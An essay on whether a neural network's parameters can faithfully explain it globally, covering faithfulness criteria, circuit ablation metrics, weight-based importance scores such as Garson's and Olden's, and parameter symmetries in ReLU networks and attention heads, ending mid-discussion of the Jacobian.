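# Can a neural network's parameters give a faithful global explanation?

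## Parameters, global explanations and what faithfulness requires

A neural network is a mathematical function that contains adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training sets them: an algorithm runs the network on many examples, measures the error and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. (In European law the phrase "main parameters" means criteria of decision, not learned numbers.) Together with the architecture, the plan of which units feed which, the finished parameters determine the network's output for every possible input. A network with one hidden layer already has the essential parts:

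f(x) = W₂·ReLU(W₁·x + b₁) + b₂

The input x is a list of numbers. The matrix W₁ holds weights, each of which multiplies one input on its way to one hidden unit. The vector b₁ holds one bias per hidden unit, which shifts the point at which that unit starts to respond. ReLU is a non-linearity that turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its outputs are the hidden units' activations, which vary with the input, while the weights and biases stay fixed. W₂ and b₂ then combine the activations into the output. Without the non-linearity, the two layers would be equivalent to a single layer with weight matrix W₂W₁, whose entries would give each input's effect on the output.

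The absolute value function is an example small enough to check by hand. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, writes it as a network with two hidden units, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The weights into the hidden units are 1 and −1, the weights out of them are both 1, and all three biases are zero. For x = −3, the first unit gives 0, the second gives 3, and the output is 3. A patient reader can work out from these seven parameters that the network drops the minus sign from negative inputs.

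Language models are much larger and have a few more kinds of parts. Most are transformers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as layers that communicate through one shared channel. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. The shared channel, called the residual stream, is a running sum at each token's position. It starts as that token's vector, and every layer adds its output to it. Attention layers contain several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's position to another's. Each head uses a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive shares that sum to one, to set how much information it takes from each position. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers act on each position separately and have the one-hidden-layer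 form above, often with a smoother non-linearity than ReLU. At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Two measures recur in work on these models. Cross-entropy loss compares predictions with real text: it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69. KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities, P and Q, with each other:

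KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i)·log(P(i)/Q(i))

The divergence is zero when the model and its simplified version give identical probabilities. If the model gives two candidate words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the simplified version gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.37. Researchers often pair such measures with ablation, which means removing a part of the network, or fixing it at a constant, and measuring what changes.

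### Local and global explanations

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. "This application failed because the applicant's income was too low" is a local explanation, since it covers one input. "Every applicant with an income above €100,000 gets a loan" is a global explanation, since it describes how the model behaves over its whole range of inputs. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) give both examples in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, a study of European legal requirements. They note that a rejected applicant will mostly want a local explanation, while questions about the safety of a whole product call for a global one. The global statement also claims more, so a single rejected applicant with an income of €120,000 would refute it.

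Fresz and colleagues separate an explanation's correctness, meaning its fit with the model, from its completeness, meaning how much of the model it captures. The most complete explanation is the entire model with all its mathematical operations, which for a neural network means the architecture and the full list of parameters. This explanation is perfectly faithful because it is the model, but it is unreadable at any realistic size. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that, unusually for a science, researchers can observe and alter every number in a network to arbitrary precision and still not understand the system. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they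 do it. The gap exists partly because one weight can serve several features at once, a phenomenon called superposition. Every usable explanation therefore selects, summarises or re-expresses the numbers, and that step can make it false.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that strict faithfulness is almost unattainable. They reasoned that an explanation approximates the model and so loses information, which means the two must differ on some inputs. They called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular models, tasks or regions of the input space.

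The argument doesn't quite follow, because a description can leave out a network's parameters and still capture its function. The description "drop the minus sign" omits all seven parameters of Olah's network but gets every output right. Such a short description works because the network is regular. Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their account of explanation on this kind of compression, but they acknowledge that the whole enterprise depends on the conjecture that humans can understand what networks learn. Nobody has produced an equally short and exact description of a large language model, so Jacovi and Goldberg's pessimism is more convincing as a forecast than as a proof.

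### Same outputs, different mechanism

In the same paper, Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier writers had distinguished but many researchers confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Their example is a judge who sees a model's estimate that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that played no part in the estimate, which they consider possibly the worst case.

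They therefore argue that human ratings of an explanation's quality cannot measure faithfulness, because a person able to judge faithfulness would already understand the model. An explanation's usefulness doesn't establish its faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because the nicer-looking explanations coincide with correct answers, but the highlighted words would have nothing to do with the model's computation.

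An explanation can be faithful to a model's predictions or to the reasoning that produces them. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many of the faithfulness tests then in use rested on an unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. They left the merit of this assumption for later discussion. Sorting algorithms, which Olah brings up in this connection, show that it is false, because different algorithms can produce the same sorted list through different steps.

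Insertion sort and merge sort return the same answer for every list, so checking their answers can't tell them apart, but making a step fail can. Given the list 4, 3, 2, 1, insertion sort moves one number at a time into its place among those before it, so the list becomes 3, 4, 2, 1, then 2, 3, 4, 1, then 1, 2, 3, 4. Merge sort first sorts the two halves separately, giving 3, 4 and 1, 2, and then merges them into 1, 2, 3, 4. If the last step fails, insertion sort returns 2, 3, 4, 1 and merge sort returns 3, 4, 1, 2. Someone who had explained a merge sort as an insertion sort would have predicted every ordinary output correctly but got this one wrong.

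An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it predicts a model's outputs on a stated range of inputs. Mechanistic faithfulness also requires it to describe the computation that produces those outputs, and so to predict what happens when parts of the model change. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this second kind explanatory faithfulness, and define it as a close match between the explanation's intermediate values and the model's activations at each layer. This is a demanding test, since two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably have to be the same algorithm, as Olah remarks. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a simple stand-in for a toy network that fails the test. The network was known to work in several successive steps, and the stand-in matched its behaviour but replaced those steps with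 a sum of one-step shortcuts.

### Three questions for any claim of faithfulness

A claim that an explanation is faithful therefore needs to specify whether the explanation is faithful to the model's outputs or its mechanism, on which inputs, and under which changes to the model.

The question about inputs matters most for global explanations, which are supposed to hold for every input but can only be tested on some. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes transformers trained on artificial languages of balanced brackets and on code completion. The researchers simplified the models' internal representations, by clustering them or reducing their dimensions, and compared the simplified models with the originals. The simplified models matched the originals well on inputs like those in training, but consistently less well on inputs that required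 systematic generalisation. Sometimes only the original generalised and sometimes only the simplified model did, and both are equally failures of faithfulness. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published explanations on the inputs where each diverged most from the full model.

Those three explanations were circuits, and most of the evidence on the question about changes also concerns circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is supposed to perform one task. The most studied example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model, and the task is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. For this task, they usually report the gap between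 the logits of the right and wrong names in the ablated model as a percentage of the gap in the full model.

The circuit's discoverers reported a faithfulness score of 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit again with small changes of method. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score, as did calculating the percentage for each prompt before averaging. The score fell when they replaced activations with those from another prompt (resample ablation) instead of an average over many prompts (mean ablation), and when they ablated at every token position instead of only at positions outside those the circuit specifies. Some combinations of methods gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, which means the ablated model gives the wrong name the higher logit. Even with the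 method held fixed, scores varied enormously between prompts, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, which explains the scores better than treating them as noise. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves whatever those sentences have in common, including the fact that a name comes next, and deletes only the information about which name. Zero ablation, which sets activations to zero, deletes both, so a circuit has to do more to pass. They confirmed this on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. When they used the same kind of ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tried recovered it perfectly.

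Later work has found the same sensitivity elsewhere, and it is sometimes severe. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions, tested throughout with resample ablation. Under mean ablation, the circuits from two models scored 0.00, while one from a third model still scored 0.92. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components, when only some belong to the circuit, can inflate its accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. They also extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models and found that circuits with different connections did the same job interchangeably, so a high score does not single out one circuit as the mechanism.

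Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether a faithfulness score can at least pick the better of two circuits of equal size. Their score was the negative of the average KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's. They judged a circuit better if it gave the same answer as the full model more often on fresh prompts. Among circuits found by four standard search methods, the score favoured the worse one in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. In a separate test, they edited a published circuit for comparing years, replacing anything from a single part to three quarters of it. The rate of wrong choices between the edited versions rose from 4.4% with resample ablation to 53.4% with zero ablation. Some of this increase should be discounted, because the measure of agreement with the full model itself used resample ablation and so was bound to match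 a score based on zero ablation poorly. The errors under resample ablation are harder to explain this way. Zero ablation did better when they compared the published circuit for the John-and-Mary task with edited versions of itself, leading to the wrong choice in only 3.9% of pairs, against 33.9% for mean ablation.

Some conclusions about circuits do not depend on the choice of ablation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, reached the same conclusions with zero and mean ablation. One of those conclusions raises a different problem for circuits. With one of their two search methods, removing a task's own circuit of attention heads and MLP layers hurt performance on that task only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing the circuits of other tasks. Explanations of single decisions are also hard to evaluate. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating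 Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different measures can rank the same two explanations of one output in opposite orders.

There is also the matter of changing several parts at once. Researchers usually replace the output of one component at a time, and Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out what this can miss. Let component A feed component B, summarise their outputs as numbers a and b, and suppose that b = m·a + c. If a researcher replaces A's output, B recomputes and the pair stays on the line b = m·a + c. If the researcher replaces B's output, A stays at its original value a₀. Every such experiment lands on one of two lines, and the expression

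(a − a₀)·(b − m·a − c)

is zero on both of them. Anyone can add a multiple of it to a correct account of the mechanism, and the altered account will fit all the same measurements while mispredicting what happens when A and B change together. The blind spot grows with the number of components. For accounts in the form of cubic polynomials, with connections of this simple kind, it takes up 30.0% of the dimensions of the space of possible accounts with two components and 71.4% with five.

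In 185 runs on three real language models, Kadu and colleagues never found that single replacements completely missed an interaction of this type. But they often detected it only weakly. In 171 of the runs, the interaction's mean-square effect was more than ten times as large when both outputs changed together. In a direct test on the John-and-Mary circuit, changing an earlier attention head altered the effect of a later one by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, so here the effect measured on one head alone still held when the other changed. Kadu and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, and it concerns one type of connection in one small model.

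## Reading importance directly from weights

The simplest way to explain a model from its parameters is to take a large weight as the sign of an important input. This works best for a linear model, which has no hidden units:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The weight w₁, which statisticians call a coefficient, is the amount y changes when x₁ rises by one unit and the other inputs stay the same. The bias b is the output when all the inputs are zero. The effect of a one-unit rise is the same whatever the inputs' values, so these few numbers describe the model's behaviour on every possible input. They are also faithful to its mechanism, because the model computes its output by multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results to the bias.

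Comparing weights with each other can mislead, because a weight's size depends on the scale of its input. If a lender's model adds 0.0002 to a score for each euro of income, the same model with income in thousands of euros has a weight of 0.2. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) gives an example in which a score depends on mood and preparation time. Mood has the larger weight, but preparation time runs from 0 to 50 and can shift the score by up to 75%, three times as much as mood can. The usual remedy is to normalise the inputs by putting them on a common scale, such as standard deviations. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) holds that, with normalised inputs, reading a higher weight as a higher contribution is undoubtedly faithful. Normalisation is needed only for ranking the inputs. The weight per euro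 is already true of the model, while a weight per standard deviation also depends on whose incomes are in the dataset.

An input's weight also depends on which other inputs the model has. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or a weak immune system. As an invented example, suppose that the risk of flu is 5%, that old age adds 20 percentage points and vaccination subtracts 5, and that 80% of vaccinated people are old, against 20% of the unvaccinated. The average risk is then 16% among the vaccinated and 9% among the rest. A linear model with vaccination as its only input will learn a weight of +7 points, and adding age as an input will change that weight to −5. Both weights describe their own models correctly,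 but anyone who took the first as evidence about vaccines would wrongly conclude that they raise the risk of flu.

If two inputs nearly always have the same value, the data can hardly determine their separate weights. The models x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 5x₁ − 3x₂ agree whenever x₁ = x₂, but for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 they give 1, 2 and 5. Small accidents in the data may determine which of them training produces. *Collinearity: a review of methods to deal with it*, written for ecologists, warns that correlated inputs inflate the variance of the weights and can lead researchers to identify the wrong inputs as relevant. It calls the problem severe when researchers fit a model in one region or period and use it in another, where the inputs may be correlated differently. Changing one input "with the others held constant" also loses much of its practical meaning if the inputs never change separately, and *Explainable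 artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls for more specialised techniques in such cases.

Lipton denies that linear models are intrinsically interpretable. He argues that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and that its weights explain little if the inputs are anonymous or heavily processed.

### A correct weight can mislead about the world

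Brain researchers often train a linear model to work out from recordings what a person is doing or perceiving, and then look at its weights to see which parts of the brain are involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed with very small examples why this goes wrong. Suppose that one sensor picks up a brain signal s together with a strong disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and that a second sensor picks up only the disturbance:

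x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

The best estimate of s is x₁ − x₂, so the weights are 1 and −1. The second sensor's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, even though the second sensor does not measure s, because subtracting its reading cancels the heartbeat.

The weight of −1 correctly shows that the model relies on the second sensor. If that sensor came loose and returned only zeros, the estimate would become s + d and the heartbeat would mask the brain signal. But it would be a mistake to infer from this reliance that the brain signal is present at that sensor. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses such weights to decide where to cut, and who might remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

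The misleading weight can even be the larger one. In their second example, the average value of x₁ differs between two conditions (1.5 in one, −1.5 in the other), while x₂ averages zero in both. The noise in the two channels is correlated, so the classifier can use x₂ to remove noise from x₁. Alone, x₁ has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving x₂ twice the weight of x₁.

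Haufe and colleagues also derive a correction, which turns the weights W into what they call activation patterns:

A = Σₓ·W·Σₛ⁻¹

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and Σₛ that of the model's outputs. For a model with a single output, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each input with that output. In the heartbeat example, the output is s. If s is uncorrelated with d, its covariance with x₁ is the variance of s and its covariance with x₂ is zero, so the pattern is (1, 0) up to scale. The pattern in the second example is also (1, 0). Weights and patterns are proportional only when the inputs are uncorrelated, which Haufe and colleagues say is hardly ever true of real brain recordings.

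The correction helps explain the brain, however, and would be misleading as an explanation of the model. Someone who explained the heartbeat model by its pattern would conclude that the model doesn't use x₂, and would not expect it to fail when the second sensor comes loose. Haufe and colleagues add that non-linear models have the same problem of interpretation, so the inputs a neural network uses can also differ from those where the signal originates.

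### Two scores for networks with a hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer, each input has one path to the output through each hidden unit. The weight from input i to hidden unit h is w(i,h), and the weight from that unit to the output is v(h). Two scores that combine these weights into one number per input have long been used in ecology, chemistry and engineering.

G. D. Garson published the older one in 1991. At each hidden unit, it divides the absolute value of every incoming weight by the sum of them all, which gives each input a share of that unit. It multiplies the share by the absolute value of the unit's output weight, adds up the results over the hidden units, and scales the totals so that they sum to 100%:

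G(i) ∝ Σₕ |v(h)|·|w(i,h)| / Σₖ |w(k,h)|

Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, explain what is wrong with the absolute values. If an input raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another, the two effects should offset each other, but Garson's score adds them up. The connection-weight score, which Olden and Jackson introduced in 2002, keeps the signs:

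C(i) = Σₕ w(i,h)·v(h)

This score is the matrix product W₂W₁, the weight that each input would have if the network had no non-linearity. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* therefore treats it as the counterpart of a regression coefficient. Olden and Jackson also proposed a significance test. The researcher shuffles the target values to remove any real relationship, retrains the network many times, and checks whether the original score stands out from those of the shuffled runs.

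A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to compare the scores:

f = ReLU(2·x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(2·x₁ − 0.5·x₂)

At the first hidden unit, x₁ has a share of 2/3 and x₂ a share of 1/3. At the second, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. Both output weights have an absolute value of 1, so the totals are 1.47 and 0.53, and Garson's score gives x₁ 73% and x₂ 27%. The signed score is 2·1 + 2·(−1) = 0 for x₁ and 1·1 + (−0.5)·(−1) = 1.5 for x₂. One score makes x₁ the more important input by far, and the other gives it no importance at all. The actual outputs are these:

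| | x₁ = −1 | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| x₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ = −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The signed score of zero is wrong as a measure of importance, because x₁ does affect the output. Zero is the correct slope for x₁ only where both hidden units are active, since f equals 1.5·x₂ there. Garson's score correctly indicates that x₁ matters, but 73% suggests an input that moves the output by itself, and x₁ does nothing when x₂ is zero. In this range, x₁ controls how strongly x₂ affects the output, from no effect when x₁ is −1 to full effect when x₁ is 1. A single number per input can't express this interaction, in which raising x₁ can increase or decrease the output depending on the sign of x₂.

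Both formulas also leave out the biases. Adding a third hidden unit, ReLU(5·x₁ + 5·x₂ − 100), with an output weight of 1 doesn't change any output in the table, because the unit outputs 0 for inputs between −1 and 1. But the signed scores rise from 0 and 1.5 to 5 and 6.5, and Garson's percentages move to 66 and 34.

A more mundane problem is that researchers use the name "Garson's score" for several formulas. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* gives the version above. *Prediction of Bonding Strength of Externally Bonded SRP Composites* gives one without the output weights, so a hidden unit that barely affects the output counts as much as one that dominates it. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* describes the version without output weights as Garson's original and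 the other as a later modification. Kingston and colleagues' equations seem to include the output weights, but these cancel because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator of each share. One reason the choice matters is that rescaling a hidden unit can change the scores from the version with output weights, even when the network's function stays the same.

### Which score does better?

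An earlier review compared eight ways of measuring importance on a real ecological dataset, where nobody knew the true importance of the inputs. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, instead generated data from relationships they had defined, trained networks on it, and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true ranking. Only the signed connection-weight score consistently ranked all the inputs correctly. Its average similarity to the true ranking was 0.92, while the other methods' averages lay between 0.28 and 0.74. Garson's score, which ecologists used most, came last.

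Eleven years later, Fischer (2015) reached the opposite result in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*. Fischer argued that most existing comparisons shared methodological shortcomings, and ran a simulation designed to avoid them. Garson's score outperformed the connection-weight score in every sample.

The two results are compatible if the better score depends on the relationships in the data. When these are close to linear, opposite signs do cancel, and a signed sum should do well. When an input acts through hidden units that respond in different circumstances, as x₁ does in f, a signed sum can erase the input's importance, while absolute values preserve it. A researcher therefore cannot use either simulation to decide which score to trust on a real problem, where the shape of the relationship is usually what the researcher wants to find out. Such simulations also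 judge a score by whether it matches the ranking planted in the data. A score may miss that ranking because the network did not learn the planted relationships. Even a match shows only that the score tracked the data, not that it describes the network's computation.

Kingston and colleagues ran into this ambiguity. They generated a time series in which each value depends on the values 1, 4 and 9 steps earlier, with weights of 0.3, −0.6 and −0.5, plus random noise. A network with just these three inputs and no hidden units had signed scores of 0.315, −0.680 and −0.555, close to the true weights. A second network had 15 inputs and two hidden units. Its largest scores by far, about 3.5 each, were for the values 12 and 13 steps earlier, which have no direct role in the series. Yet the two networks had almost identical prediction errors, 0.544 and 0.542, and their plotted outputs nearly coincided.

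Kingston and colleagues concluded that the larger network had learned the wrong relationship, and that an error measure alone would have hidden this. The first conclusion is doubtful, because if the scores of 3.5 measured real effects on the output, the larger network's predictions should have differed greatly from the smaller one's. It seems at least as likely that the signed score misrepresented the network, for instance because the hidden units responded only weakly to large inputs.

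Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, make the more basic criticism of both scores that no score based only on the weights can be right. They recommend partial derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes with each input at a given data point. The derivatives depend on the non-linearity and the input values as well as the weights. In the two-input example with x₂ = 1, the derivative for x₁ is 0, 2 and 0 at x₁ = −1, 0 and 1, which matches the way the output rises and then levels off.

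This is more accurate, but it gives up having a single number that holds everywhere, and summarizing the derivatives can make them cancel again. One summary that Pizarroso and colleagues propose is the mean derivative over the dataset. At x₁ = 0, the derivative for x₁ is 2 when x₂ = 1 and −2 when x₂ = −1, so the mean over these two points is again zero. They also state that if a network predicts well enough, its derivatives will be the same regardless of its training or structure, but this can't be true in general when inputs are correlated. The models x₁ + x₂ and 5x₁ − 3x₂ predict equally well on data where the two inputs are always equal, yet the first has derivatives 1 and 1 and the second has derivatives 5 and −3.

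### Use in 2025 and 2026

Despite this, both scores are still in use. NeuralNetTools, a widely used package for the statistical language R, computes both, and RDocumentation (2022) lists 4,867 downloads a month for it. The package's guide on CRAN, the main archive of R software, presents the cancelling of opposite signs as an advantage of the connection-weight score. It also warns that users should compare the values only between inputs of the same model.

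Applied scientists still publish results that depend on these scores. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* (April 2026) trained a network on 10,885 survey responses from the Chinese city of Wuhan and used Garson's method to rank 54 aspects of city life by their influence on happiness. The formula it attributes to Garson contains squared weights and matches none of the usual versions. *Prediction of thermodynamic properties of aqueous carbohydrates solution* (July 2025) prints another version, which takes absolute values of the input weights but leaves the output weights signed. As printed, this formula would divide by zero in the two-input example, because the denominator reduces to the sum of the output weights, 1 − 1.

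*A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols*, a chemistry paper from October 2025, provides a favourable case for the scores. The sensor measures two similar compounds, 2-nitrophenol and 4-nitrophenol, from two peaks of electric current. Garson's method ranked each compound's own peak as the more important for estimating its concentration, which makes chemical sense. The paper also includes the network's weights, so readers can compute the signed score too. For the first three hidden units in the table for 2-nitrophenol, Garson's score is 59% for the compound's own peak and 41% for the other, while the signed scores are 2.09 and −1.52. Both scores give the same ranking, but the minus sign indicates that the network may be using the second peak to subtract interference from the first, much as the heartbeat model uses its second sensor.

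*Type 2 diabetes prediction without labs*, a medical study by Kiran, Xie and colleagues from January 2026, relies more heavily on the scores. They used records of 15,774 people from UK Biobank, a large British health database, half of whom developed type 2 diabetes. They trained separate networks for the two groups, multiplied the signed weights through two hidden layers to get each variable's influence on the others, and took the median over 50 networks. They report that foods which stabilised mood in healthy people were associated with distress in the diabetes group, and that such reversals were consistent across networks.

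Taking the median of 50 networks is a sensible protection against chance results from a single training run, but it doesn't protect against an error that all 50 share, such as the signed score's failure to capture non-linearity. The conclusion also depends on comparing scores between models, which the R package's guide warns against. Comparing signs is probably safer than comparing sizes. But in the two-input example, raising x₁ can increase the output only when x₂ is positive and decrease it only when x₂ is negative. Two groups with different typical values of x₂ could therefore appear to differ in the sign of x₁'s effect even if the same function described both.

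Some researchers do test the ranking. *Optimizing sonication-assisted hydrodistillation of Cinnamomum tamala essential oil*, from March 2026, compared the connection-weight ranking for oil yield with a separate statistical model, and both put the same ultrasound setting first. *A Precise Apple Quality Prediction Model Integrating Driving Factor Screening*, from December 2025, ranked its inputs by connection weights and then excluded them one at a time to see how much accuracy the model lost. This second check would catch an input like x₁, which has a score of zero but a real effect. It can still miss an input that has a close substitute, because the model may lose little accuracy when that input is excluded.

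## Different weights that compute the same function

The scores above are calculated from one set of weights, but infinitely many other sets usually compute the same function. A change to the parameters that leaves the output the same for every input is called a symmetry. If a symmetry can make a weight ten times larger, the size of that weight can't be a fact about the function the network computes.

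### Reordering and rescaling hidden units

The simplest symmetry is reordering. If two hidden units in a layer swap places and keep their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order, so a unit's position in the layer doesn't affect the function. A layer of m units has m! possible orders, which is 6 for three units and 3,628,800 for ten, and the counts for successive layers multiply.

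ReLU units also allow rescaling, because ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive number c. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c makes its activation c times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the change. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and no biases:

f = 5·ReLU(0.2·x₁) + 1·ReLU(1·x₂)

Rescaling the first unit with c = 10 gives

f = 0.5·ReLU(2·x₁) + 1·ReLU(1·x₂)

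Both versions compute ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), which treats the two inputs alike. But x₂ has the larger incoming weight in the first version (1 against 0.2), and x₁ has the larger one in the second (2 against 1). The ranking of the outgoing weights also reverses. The variant of Garson's score that includes output weights assigns x₁ 83% of the importance in the first version and 33% in the second. The signed connection-weight score is 1 for both inputs in both versions, because c cancels out of each product.

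Training doesn't make the scale informative either. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) cites earlier findings that symmetries of this kind keep certain "imbalance" quantities constant during idealised training with infinitely small steps. For a ReLU unit, one such quantity is the sum of its squared incoming weights and bias minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Because this difference keeps its initial value, it reflects the random initialisation and not the task.

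Other non-linearities have other symmetries. Reordering units works for all of them, but rescaling fails for sigmoid and tanh, which are S-shaped and level off, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes. With tanh, flipping the signs of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) also covers softmax. Adding the same vector to the weights behind every score shifts all the scores equally, which doesn't change the softmax outputs. A single token's unembedding weights in a language model are therefore meaningful only relative to those of other tokens.

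### Attention heads

An attention head has much more freedom. Its query and key matrices turn each token's vector into two shorter vectors, and the dot product of one position's query with another position's key is the score that goes into the softmax. With token vectors written as rows, the score is

(xₘ·W_Q)·(xₙ·W_K)ᵀ = xₘ·(W_Q·W_Kᵀ)·xₙᵀ

An attention head's query and key matrices affect its attention scores only through their product, W_Q·W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix U, replacing W_Q with W_Q·Uᵀ and W_K with W_K·U⁻¹ leaves this product the same. A suitable U can set any single query weight to zero. The head's value matrix extracts the information to be moved, and its output matrix writes that information to the residual stream. Only the product of these two matrices has a fixed meaning, too, because there is nothing non-linear between them. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions*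 (2026) concludes that value directions and individual projection matrices are not uniquely identifiable.

Many current language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, worked out how this changes the symmetries. The score contains a rotation R between the two matrices, W_Q·R·W_Kᵀ, so U cancels only if it commutes with every such rotation. That restricts U to separate 2×2 blocks, each of which can only rotate and scale a pair of coordinates. For a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces U from 4,096 free numbers to 64. The symmetries of the value and output matrices are unaffected. The product W_Q·W_Kᵀ is still the same under every remaining symmetry, but it describes attention only at distance zero, so a reader also needs the products for other distances.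 The older sinusoidal encoding, which adds position vectors to the input, leaves the original symmetries unchanged.

Tran and colleagues also proved that a rotary attention layer has no further symmetries apart from reordering the heads. The proof requires all the matrices to have full rank and the heads to have distinct, non-zero query–key products, conditions that almost all weight settings meet. Wang and Wang (2026) reached a matching classification in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* and counted over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters. That is only about 1% of the total, but a general U changes every weight in the matrices it acts on. Wang and Wang also confirmed, on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, that the permitted transformations preserve outputs to machine precision and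 that others cause large errors.

The classification for whole models is less settled. Wang and Wang describe a model's symmetries as the combination of its layers' symmetries. Tran and colleagues say that nobody has a complete account across layers, and they mention one symmetry that involves all layers at once, a rotation of the whole residual stream. This rotation is an exact symmetry only in models that use RMSNorm normalisation. In those models, a single coordinate of the residual stream has no meaning of its own, because the rotation changes the coordinates without changing the function.

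Engineers already use this freedom. *GaugeQuant* (2026) rotates value and output matrices to suppress outliers, which make a model harder to store at low precision. Query heads often share a value matrix, and those that do must also share the rotation.

Symmetry accounts for much of the apparent difference between trained networks too. Tran and colleagues repeatedly replaced the first attention layer of six-layer transformers with random weights and retrained only that layer. Halfway between two of the resulting weight settings, the loss was higher than at either end. Reordering the heads to match left about 62% to 91% of this rise, depending on the dataset and position encoding. Also transforming the matrices inside each head left 7% to 12%. But when they retrained entire models on large datasets, alignment did not remove the rise. Those models may really differ, or the alignment may have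 missed the best match. Tran and colleagues say there is generally no way to rule out the second possibility.

### What stays the same

Symmetry prevents us from interpreting single raw weights, but it doesn't prevent us from interpreting quantities that it leaves unchanged. One such quantity is the product of the weights along a path from an input through one unit per layer to an output. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) proves that rescaling a unit leaves this product unchanged, because the weight into the unit is multiplied by c and the weight out of it by 1/c. Reordering units only relabels the paths. But a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units each has a billion paths between each input and each output, which is far too many to read.

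Another candidate is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For one ReLU layer with incoming weights wₕ and outgoing weights vₕ, it is a sum over the units that are active on the input x:

J(x) = Σₕ vₕ·wₕᵀ

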